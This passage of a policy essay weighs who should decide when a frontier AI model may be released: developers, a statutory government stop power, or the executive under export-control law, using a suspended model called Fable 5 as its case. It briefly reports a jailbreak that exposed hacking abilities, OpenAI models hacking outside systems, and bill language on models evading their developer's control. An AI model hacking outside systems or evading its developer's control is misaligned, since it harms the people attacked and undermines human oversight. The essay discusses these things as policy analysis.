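Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official said the administration was also talking to "many more" companies, and a source told Axios that staff would go through the framework with companies on August 4. Goryachev (2026), in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, a post on a personal blog, reports that Meta also reviewed the framework that week.

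Trump's order classified the benchmarking process and the threshold, but not the framework. Asked about this, the official said that something being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The official was claiming discretion more than giving a reason. There is a reasonable case for hiding the threshold, since a developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it. It is harder to see a reason for hiding the procedure for choosing trusted partners or the rules that protect a company's intellectual property.

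Smaller developers complained about the arrangement. Companies that took part in the drafting had seen the proposed terms before they had to plan releases around them, while other companies might have to guess whether the framework would cover their next model. In autumn 2026 the government also refused to hand documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit organisation. If officials advise and developers decide, the public can judge the arrangement only if it knows roughly what advice officials are supposed to give and when.

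### Anthropic's delay of its next model

Anthropic gave an example of a developer holding itself back when Amodei announced on November 30, 2026, that it would start pretraining its next models in January at the earliest instead of in November, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts on people's intentions and values. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. Amodei said the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over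 safety concerns*), and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

Anthropic had made two separate decisions, although some news reports called this a delayed release. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) distinguishes the postponed training from a pause in the general release of new frontier models, which had already pushed back some launches. The company paused those releases because its misuse classifiers were, in Amodei's words, "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). It had also limited its employees' use of one model while it improved monitoring. Only the pause in releases was a deployment decision, since the postponed training affected a model that did not yet exist.

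Government testing almost certainly had no direct part in the training delay, because officials had no model to test. Amodei gave internal reasons for the delay, and none of the press accounts mentions a government finding or request. Tests of earlier models might have shaped Anthropic's general thinking about security, but there is no public evidence of that.

The pause in releases is harder to assess. Amodei wrote that "we found" the classifiers inadequate, which suggests that Anthropic's own staff reached the conclusion. However, the company had promised in the summer to let officials test its models and safeguards, so a government result could have contributed. Anthropic had another reason to be cautious, since Lutnick could still bring back the June restrictions. On the available evidence, the pause was Anthropic's own decision, but whether government testing informed it is unknown.

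Both decisions show that a developer can hold back without an order. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But he does not think self-restraint is enough, even though his company offers the best recent example of it. In the same essay, he asked Congress to take some of the decision away from developers. He wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and he suggested blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

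### Commercial pressure on the developer's judgement

The main objection to letting the developer decide is that it has money at stake. It earns revenue from a launch and may lose customers to a rival if it waits, while much of the harm from a bad release would fall on people outside the company. Even if the developer knows the most about the model, it may underestimate the risk.

Developers admit that the pressure exists. Amodei (2026) wrote in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can make the dangers of AI worse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed but questioned whether the industry should police itself at all, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology,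 argues that no single company should have the discretion to release systems that undermine national security.

Some evidence suggests that the pressure affects decisions. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, though that report doesn't establish that money was the reason. Amodei's own proposals are more telling. He would like companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic will try a wait of 14 days on its own. The company describes this as an experiment that it may extend, which may partly explain the short period. Still, the difference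 gives a rough idea of how much less a developer will do alone than it thinks the whole industry should do.

Defenders reply, among other things, that legal liability already gives a company reason to be careful. Amodei himself rejects the claim that liability is enough, and Mowshowitz agrees, arguing that the incentives are misaligned. A court normally awards compensation after the damage, and a company cannot pay more than it has. A lawsuit would therefore be least adequate in the worst cases that developers plan for.

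Amodei's preferred reply is that competition can reward caution, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He says many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. The mechanism is plausible, since AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers, but Amodei's evidence is his own experience of hiring. Mowshowitz objects that a company that must lead the field to set an example also pushes its rivals to go faster. He thinks Anthropic sometimes accepts a short-term disadvantage to do the right thing and sometimes does not.

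Anthropic's share price on the day of the announcement gives Amodei's position only weak support. Nolan reports that the shares rose by roughly 7% when trading opened, so investors did not obviously punish the delay. But that is one morning's price, and buyers may have been responding to weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. A six-week delay by a company near the front of the field is also weak evidence of what a company would do if it were falling behind.

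Another reply is that people other than officials can check a developer's judgement. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the president's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour, a separate internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes problems.

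This would help with honest mistakes and with executives who ignore their own staff. It is less certain to help when the whole company stands to gain from a launch, because the board committee is part of the company. The accord created no regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

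Anthropic has gone further by giving outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, access to its models similar to an employee's. These evaluators could notice if executives were playing down a risk. But their access also weakens one argument for developer control, that the developer knows the model best. If outsiders can learn nearly as much about a model as staff do, the developer's superior knowledge is partly a result of who gets access, and government testers could acquire it in the same way.

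Finally, defenders can point out that officials are under pressure too. The June order to Anthropic came after months of conflict with the administration, though a White House official denied a link. Governments are also not always more cautious than developers, and one that wants its country to lead in AI may advise a developer to launch sooner. In June the administration was more cautious than both developers, but its stated goal in its fact sheet was to have the "best and safest tech" in use "rapidly".

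This is a good argument against assuming that officials would decide better, but the developer would still have its own bias. Under a purely advisory system, the best protection against that bias is for outsiders to see what advice the developer received and how it responded. The classified benchmark and the unpublished framework make that difficult, so for now outsiders depend largely on what developers choose to disclose.

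## The view that government should have a legal power to stop a release

Supporters of a legal power to stop releases accept that developers usually know their own models best, and would leave most launches to them. But they think someone outside the company should be able to block the rare model that looks very dangerous. They want legislators to settle in advance who can do this, what evidence they need, how long a stop can last and who hears the appeal. The European Union and China already have laws of this kind. Congress has not passed one, but members and companies have drafted several.

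### The case for a law

A developer imposes risks on people who never agreed to them. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main bill on advanced AI before Congress, treats safeguards as adequate when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, counting the probability and size of both. A company that counts only its own gains and losses can reach a different answer. Suppose a model would earn its developer $5 billion and bring users another $3 billion in benefits, but has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, which exceeds the $8 billion in total benefits. But a company worth $100 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion, and the launch looks profitable. These figures are invented, but a developer's expected loss will be smaller than the expected damage whenever the possible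 damage exceeds what the developer could pay.

Competition makes the problem worse because each developer does best by launching while its rivals wait, even if every developer might prefer that all of them wait. Anthropic made a similar argument about disclosure when it endorsed California's SB 53, warning that without a legal requirement, companies could face growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes. A law removes that incentive by applying to reluctant companies too.

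Supporters also want equal treatment and a right of appeal. In June the Commerce Department's order took Fable 5 offline while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, although Anthropic said GPT-5.5 could find the same software flaws. A statute could require officials to apply one standard to equally capable models and explain any difference in treatment. It could also give the company a formal decision to appeal, which an informal request does not. Some critics of the June order share this view. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026), a statement from a group of security researchers, calls for a more grounded and transparent process but accepts that states have a right to regulate their companies.

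### Antitrust law and agreements to wait

Developers that want to slow down together can't simply agree to do so. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A joint promise to delay products could be one, and good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Anthropic was able to postpone its training run in November because it decided alone. If it had exchanged promises to delay with OpenAI and Google, customers could have sued all three.

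The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on September 18, alleging that their leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Similar public statements are weak evidence of an agreement, since executives can reach the same opinion separately. But a successful antitrust plaintiff can collect three times the damages, so even a weak case may make company lawyers wary of safety talks with rivals. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover such talks. OpenAI's Altman said that safety work need not wait for one.

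A waiver would protect companies that wanted to cooperate but would not bind a company that refused. A law that imposed the same conditions on every company would make a private agreement unnecessary. American courts generally protect companies that lobby together for a law, even one that would limit competition.

Guidance from regulators would be a more modest option than a formal antitrust exemption. The US Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group, reported in *AI & Antitrust* that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance. Guidance could reassure companies that they may share jailbreak reports or test methods. It probably would not make them comfortable promising jointly to delay launches, and launch timing is where they face the most competitive pressure.

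### From licences to powers of intervention

Early proposals went further than most current American ones. In May 2023, Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to withdraw a licence. Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, 2023) made a detailed case for regulation, arguing that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and that models can spread quickly through theft or open release. It described industry self-regulation as a useful first step that would not be enough. It proposed safety standards, reports to regulators and enforcement powers, possibly including licences to deploy or even train the riskiest models. It also warned that licensing could slow innovation and favour established companies.

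The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, later drafted a model law for a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. According to Mowshowitz in *RTFB*, the agency would have monitored AI hardware and had emergency powers against imminent threats.

Under a licensing system, a developer must wait for permission to launch a model. The main American bills now propose a power of intervention instead, which lets a developer launch unless an authority stops it. The government, rather than the developer, then has to act and usually has to justify itself. Ordinary launches don't have to wait for approval, but officials may learn of a danger only after the public has the model.

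Anthropic supports such a power. In its June 12 statement, it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that the order Anthropic had just received did not meet those standards. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published the same month, set out options for such a process. An agency could act if a developer had not published the required reports, if the outside evaluator was unqualified or lacked enough access, or if an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further launches or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. One option would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. Another would require it to go to court, with temporary measures available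 in an emergency.

### Four designs

Articles 91 to 93 of the EU AI Act allow the European Commission to demand information, test a model and have it withdrawn, under certain conditions. The Commission can test a model if the developer's information was insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. If such a test raises a "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission can request new safeguards.

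Developers' duties under the EU AI Act began on August 2, 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Commission has said it will focus on whether companies that signed its voluntary code of practice are following it, and that signatories can expect "increased trust". A signatory that follows the code would therefore probably face questions well before an order.

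China's system of security assessment and filing is the closest to a licence. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the mainland public a generative AI service able to influence opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice the regulator treats this as a condition of launch for public chatbots. It can also have a service suspended for serious violations. The technical standard behind the assessment deals largely with prohibited political content, discrimination and violations of people's rights, so passing it is little evidence of whether a model can break into computers.

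Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with support from both parties, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk would have to be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm would also have to arise in one of the ways the bill lists, such as the model helping with a biological or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

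The Secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, without a technical assessment. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explained in writing why the danger was too close to wait. The order would take effect on delivery and last at most 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing within the first 10 days, and the department would have to hold and decide it within 30 days. The Secretary would have to show "adequate evidence" at the hearing, but the judge would be the Secretary or an officer the Secretary had chosen.

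A final order would need a written finding that states its factual basis. It would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn it if it was arbitrary or unlawful. An order could cover a whole model or only particular users or uses, and it would have to state the conditions for lifting it. Violating an order could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations could lead to prison.

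Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill on October 16, 2026. The draft sets the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for the order and show that the risk was foreseeable and imminent. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

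Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, described the text as discussion language for a few congressional offices. In December Amodei said that he had not read it and that his staff had gone beyond their intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

| | EU AI Act | China's rules | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
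|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Breach of the Act or a serious systemic risk | Public launch of a covered service | Present or impending catastrophic risk | Foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk |
| **Who decides** | European Commission | Cyberspace Administration of China | Commerce Secretary | Federal judge, on Commerce's petition |
| **Standard of proof** | Measure must be "necessary and appropriate" | Developer must satisfy the regulator | Preliminary determination at first, then a written finding | Commerce must persuade a judge who owes it no deference |
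| **Time limit on a stop** | None fixed | None fixed | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | None reported |
| **Appeal** | EU courts | Administrative review or lawsuit | Departmental hearing; court only after a final order | Higher court, under ordinary rules |

### Fable 5 under each design

Suppose each of these designs had been in force on June 12, 2026, when officials were weighing Amazon's jailbreak and the calls from other companies. Anthropic disputed the danger and said it knew of no jailbreak that had led to harm.

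China's rules would have required Anthropic to complete the assessment and filing before offering Fable 5 to the mainland public, so the regulator could have kept the model off the market indefinitely. But the assessment deals mostly with content, so the regulator might have approved a model with this weakness.

The European Commission could not have used its powers on June 12, because they would not take effect for another seven weeks. Had they been in force, the Commission would probably have asked Anthropic for information and then tested the model. The Act's procedural rules normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure, although it can skip this step in an emergency. A withdrawal would therefore probably have taken weeks and would have applied only in Europe.

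The FRONTIER Act would have allowed a stop that same afternoon. Lutnick could have made a preliminary determination, written down why there was no time for notice and sent the order. Unlike the actual letter, as Anthropic described it, the order would have had to give details of the danger. It would also have had to state any fix that would remove the danger and the conditions for lifting the order.

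It is more doubtful whether the order would have been justified. The bill covers help with cyber weapons only if that help is "not publicly available", and Anthropic could have argued that GPT-5.5 already provided it. Commerce could have answered that the bill's separate exemption for public information does not cover information available only from other AI models. Even without that dispute, a few minor flaws fall far short of $1 billion in damage. If Fox Business was right that other companies had unlocked the model's full hacking abilities, the government's case would have been much stronger.

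Apart from constitutional claims, the bill does not let a judge review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. A provisional order served on June 12 could have lasted until July 27. The actual controls ended on June 30, so a provisional order could have covered the entire Fable shutdown without any court examining it. Anthropic would have received clearer reasons and a departmental hearing, but perhaps no decision from that hearing before the model returned.

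Under Anthropic's draft bill, government lawyers would have had to take Amazon's report to a judge. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that the judge would sit in Washington, D.C. Federal judges can act within a day in urgent cases, so speed was not necessarily the obstacle. The evidence was a bigger problem for the government, because the judge would have had to find that a catastrophe was imminent and weigh the harm of cutting off the model's users. Based on the public evidence, the judge would probably have refused the request, leaving Fable 5 online.

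### Objections

Regulation may end up serving the large companies it is supposed to control, because they can afford lawyers and compliance staff and they help to write the rules. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* pointed out that Anthropic published its framework while it was fighting the Pentagon in court and preparing to sell shares.

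Critics of licensing usually worry that large companies will use strict rules to keep out smaller rivals. The FRONTIER Act limits that danger by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The leaked draft raised the opposite worry, that a large company would weaken the rules for itself, because developers could pay their own evaluators, who would register with the government but need no licence. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI, quoted by Hashim, expected evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

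The House bill responds to this by licensing evaluators, requiring them to be independent of the industry and letting officials revoke their licences. Anthropic's June framework had also suggested exploring licences and proposed assigning highly rated evaluators to developers at random. The leaked draft was weaker on this point than the company's earlier ideas, though Hashim thought it was better than the House bill on company security and on AI systems that automate AI research.

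A system of advance approval delays safe models along with dangerous ones, so users have to wait for tools that could, for example, help them repair software. This is a serious objection to licensing, but it applies much less to a power to intervene, which affects only the models that officials try to stop.

The greater danger with a power of intervention may be that the government acts too late. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argues that officials should be able to take a model down first and dispute it afterwards, because some AI accidents may be irreversible. Cimino had compared the draft to American law on urgent workplace dangers, under which officials also go to court. Mowshowitz replied that those dangers are smaller, and that workplace officials can get a temporary order without first notifying the employer.

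His argument depends on a mistaken stop doing little harm, which is not always the case. The June order cut off every Fable user and, in his own view, damaged American companies' reputation for reliability abroad. Still, a wrongful shutdown that ends after a few weeks is easier to repair than a successful attack on a power grid. This is a good reason to allow an emergency order before a full hearing, provided that it expires quickly. Anthropic's framework included a similar option, a temporary measure that would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

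Officials may not know enough to use the power well, and if their review has a deadline, a release may go ahead only because they lacked the staff to finish in time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made this point about a proposal for compulsory CAISI tests before release. Under that plan, CAISI could not block a launch, and the developer could go ahead if the tests were not finished in time, so the requirement's strength would depend on CAISI's capacity to meet the deadline.

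The House bill would give rule-making and licensing to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write several sets of rules. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises how little the bill does to establish the official's office. Supporters can answer that the government would not have to do all the technical work. Licensed evaluators would have continuing access to the largest developers and would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. This would help detect danger, but the government would still need someone able to judge a disputed report. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary before making a finding but would not need the Under Secretary's agreement.

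A president's appointee, such as the Commerce Secretary, could use a safety power to punish a company for something else. Anthropic was already in conflict with the administration when the June order arrived. Officials might not need to issue an order, since a private threat could persuade a company to change its plans. Cimino defended the court's role in Anthropic's draft partly on these grounds, saying that the power to halt a model "should be guarded against abuse", but accepted that the standard must not be so high that the government could never use it.

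Supporters reply that the government has already shown it can stop a model without a specific law, and that a statute would at least make officials give reasons, inform Congress and eventually defend themselves in court. The House bill also makes its emergency procedure the only way any federal official, including the president, can restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) presents this exclusivity as a central feature of the power.

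That protection may be limited, because it depends on the reason officials give. Lutnick's June letter cited the danger that foreign military intelligence users would obtain the models, so a future Secretary might use export controls again and argue that the new procedure did not apply. Anthropic's draft would bar other agencies from suspending a model, but Cimino said it would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. Unless Congress also limits those powers, officials who find the new procedure too demanding could use them instead.

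## The view that the executive should act with the powers it already has

In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted two AI models under a 2018 export-control law, without waiting for Congress to write a procedure for stopping models. A senior official has since told Congress that the administration could do the same to others. On this view, developers may release most models without asking anyone, but officials who see a serious danger should use their existing national security powers at once, and Congress can legislate later if it wants to.

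### The administration's case

Much of the case for this view is that a model can be misused or copied soon after release. A jailbreak is often a way of wording a request, so someone who finds one can post it online and strangers can use it the same day. Foreign developers can also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means sending the model a very large number of questions and training their own model on the answers. They still have those answers if the original model is withdrawn a month later.

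Officials may also know things they cannot publish. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a fear that China had gained access to Mythos. It was unclear which organisation had got in, how it had done so, or how the White House had found out. If the information came from an informant or an intercepted message, the government could not have explained itself fully without risking the source.

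Congress had nothing ready at the time of the June order, and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act introduced it almost six weeks later. But export law already covered software and technical knowledge as well as machinery. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out the argument that a frontier model is exactly the kind of "dual-use" technology, useful to both civilians and armed forces, that this law exists to govern.

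The view also has some appeal for developers, because a power that officials rarely use places no burden on most companies. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", S&P Global reported.

### How export-control law reached an AI model

The Commerce Department normally publishes a list of items that need a licence for certain destinations. AI models were not on it. A Biden-era rule would have added model weights, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule in May 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick needed to control an unlisted product quickly, so he used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter.

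Under section 744.22 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations, a company needs a licence if it knows that its product is going to military intelligence users in China, Russia or several other named countries. Paragraph (b) also lets the bureau inform a company that it needs a licence because there is an "unacceptable risk" of that happening, even if the company did not know of the risk and has done nothing wrong.

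Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Kessler said it does not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The recipient may apply for a licence, but under the regulation officials start from a presumption of denial. Commerce has regularly used these letters to block sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that Nvidia received some as recently as 2025.

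Lutnick's letter also relied on section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. In the text reproduced by LegalFix, the power applies to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which calls for an interagency process with a public comment period. Four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether his department had followed that process. Kessler's remark about sign-off doesn't answer their question, because he was talking about the separate process for reviewing licences.

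The order reached people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule. A foreigner who learns how to build a controlled technology can take that knowledge home, so the rules treat the learning itself as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) counts releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If Anthropic gives a Canadian engineer in San Francisco access to controlled technology, that counts as an export to Canada. The rule exempts US citizens and lawful permanent residents, but many AI researchers work in America on temporary visas.

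That is why the duty extended to Anthropic's own staff. It also extended to its customers' staff. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses that a foreign employee might unknowingly use a restricted model through a company tool that automatically passes requests to it.

### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce clearly has the power to send "is informed" letters, but it is much less clear that this power covers someone typing a question into a chatbot. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal framework "facially plausible" and distinguished three things the government might be controlling.

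| What the government controls | Whom this reaches | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who handle them | Little difficulty in treating weights as technology, but ordinary users never receive them |
| Dangerous answers, such as working attack code | Foreign users who ask for them | The letter named the models and did not mention particular answers |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user, and foreign staff who only use the model | Commerce has long treated remote use of software as outside export law |

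The order covered all use, and this is the part of it with the weakest legal support. Under *15 C.F.R. § 734.15* (2016), a company releases technology when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that "reveals" the technology or source code, or receives either in a spoken or written exchange. A Fable user in Paris sends a question to a server and gets an answer, but never sees the weights or the code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on the bureau's website in June.

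In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. The bill had not become law by June. Its existence suggests that many legislators thought Commerce lacked the power to control remote use.

The government's best answer may be distillation. If a rival can rebuild part of the model from enough of its answers, then using the model does reveal some of its technology. Harvard Law Review doubts this would persuade a court. Programmers can sometimes recover source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs. The comparison isn't perfect, because Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories use distillation on a large scale. But it is hard to see how the argument could cover someone who asks Fable a few questions about a spreadsheet.

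Another problem is that the order covered citizens of every foreign country, while the military-intelligence rule names particular places, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the public record gave some factual basis for fearing diversion to foreign military intelligence, but called a worldwide requirement on those grounds "without precedent".

### What a court could do

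A company that thinks a federal agency has acted arbitrarily can usually ask a judge to set the decision aside under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). But Section 4821 of the 2018 law, published by GovInfo, exempts most export-control decisions from the APA's rules on judicial review and public consultation. The export law of 1979 also exempted Commerce from this kind of review, according to the National Academies Press.

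Courts can still hear claims that officials violated the Constitution or went beyond what the statute allows. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which removed most of what the company wanted the court to undo.

A court challenge would have been hard to win. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) notes that courts give the government considerable leeway on national security, and that the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk was still in force in June, although some commentators had expected it to fail as soon as it reached a court. A developer whose main product is offline also loses money every day, so it has good reason to negotiate even if it expects to win eventually.

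### The charge of informal licensing

Critics say the government has created a licensing system without admitting it. Roytburg and Nolan quote Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who said officials were using existing laws to create "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, who once advised the Trump administration on AI, said the country had been under an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, "with no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power or public transparency".

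A licensing system can work through fear of what will happen to a company that doesn't ask permission, even if, as the administration can reply, most developers have never needed permission and the June 2 executive order disclaims any licensing requirement. An administration official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration first. Another person familiar with the matter said companies would not dare to cross the White House, and called the result a "de-facto licensing regime".

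Kessler's testimony is better evidence because he gave it publicly and under his own name. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that any company departing from the process in the executive order now knows that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict its models. He was describing a voluntary framework with a penalty for companies that stay out, although the order itself contains no such penalty.

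A formal licensing system would at least have published criteria and a way to appeal. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, the four members of Congress, two from each party, asked what standard Commerce had applied, whether it had tested other models against the same standard, and who would decide when access could return. They requested answers by June 26. The criticism also comes from groups that otherwise disagree about regulation. The Cato Institute, which generally opposes it, wrote that AI laboratories would "constantly be looking over their shoulder". Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by a writer who supports AI oversight, complained that officials had chosen "the fastest and least answerable instrument" available.

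Loveless gives the best reply. If a jailbreak might give foreigners cyber weapons, the cautious course is to "stop the deemed export first and adjudicate the technical merits later". The criteria can follow once the danger has passed. There is precedent in the chip trade, where private letters often come before public rules, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains. Kessler said he expected the government to write more rules on model releases. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters report that by the end of June Isaac Harris, director of the non-profit Frontier Security Institute, thought a process for American models was emerging.

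This is a good defence of a short emergency order, but a weaker one of keeping the criteria private for months afterwards, especially as Commerce could publish some without Congress. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest that the department could use an existing holding category for items it has not yet classified to list the technical features that make a model a concern. Every developer would then know roughly where the limit was, and officials could still use the letters for a model trained to fall just below it.

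### Speed, accuracy and proportion in the June order

The executive's main advantage is supposed to be speed. In the case of the June order, officials heard about Amazon's jailbreak on a Thursday, and both models were offline by Friday night. No legislature could have acted that quickly, and few courts would have.

The order looks slower if measured from before the launch, when the government took part in the tests of Fable's safeguards. Officials who thought any successful jailbreak of a model this capable was unacceptable could have objected then. They may not have understood the risk until Amazon's researchers showed it to them, but in that case the quick order was partly making up for a late assessment.

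Accuracy is harder to judge, because officials gave more than one reason. Lutnick cited foreign military intelligence in his letter. Sacks wrote that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon", and Semafor reported worries about Chinese access to Mythos. These reasons could all be true, but they call for different remedies. A classifier that blocks a jailbreak of Fable would not stop a Chinese organisation from using Mythos through a business partner, and a list of approved Mythos customers would not prevent the Fable jailbreak. The settlement included both measures, so officials may well have had both worries.

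On June 12 Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, and that the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Security experts wrote in an open letter against the order that AI had been finding bugs and writing working exploits "at superhuman levels since last year" (Fortune, 2026).

An official gave Axios a partial answer, saying that other models were not national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. On this reasoning, the ability behind the safeguards was what mattered, and Amazon's small success was a warning that someone else might get much further. A cautious official could reasonably have acted on that warning for a few days, so the order was defensible as a precaution. But officials have not shown that it was correct. To keep it in place for 18 days, the government needed evidence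 that somebody could reach the more dangerous abilities, and it has not published any.

The order does worst on proportionality. Axios reported that Anthropic was already blocking users in adversary countries, so most of the people the order cut off were Americans or citizens of friendly states. Going further made some sense, since a Chinese buyer can work through a company in a third country. But that does not explain why the order included Anthropic's foreign engineers, whom the company may have needed to fix the problem. Lutnick exempted them for Mythos two weeks later. Officials might also have considered licensing Fable on the condition that it pass all hacking-related requests to a weaker model, which is close to how Anthropic now handles the requests it blocks.

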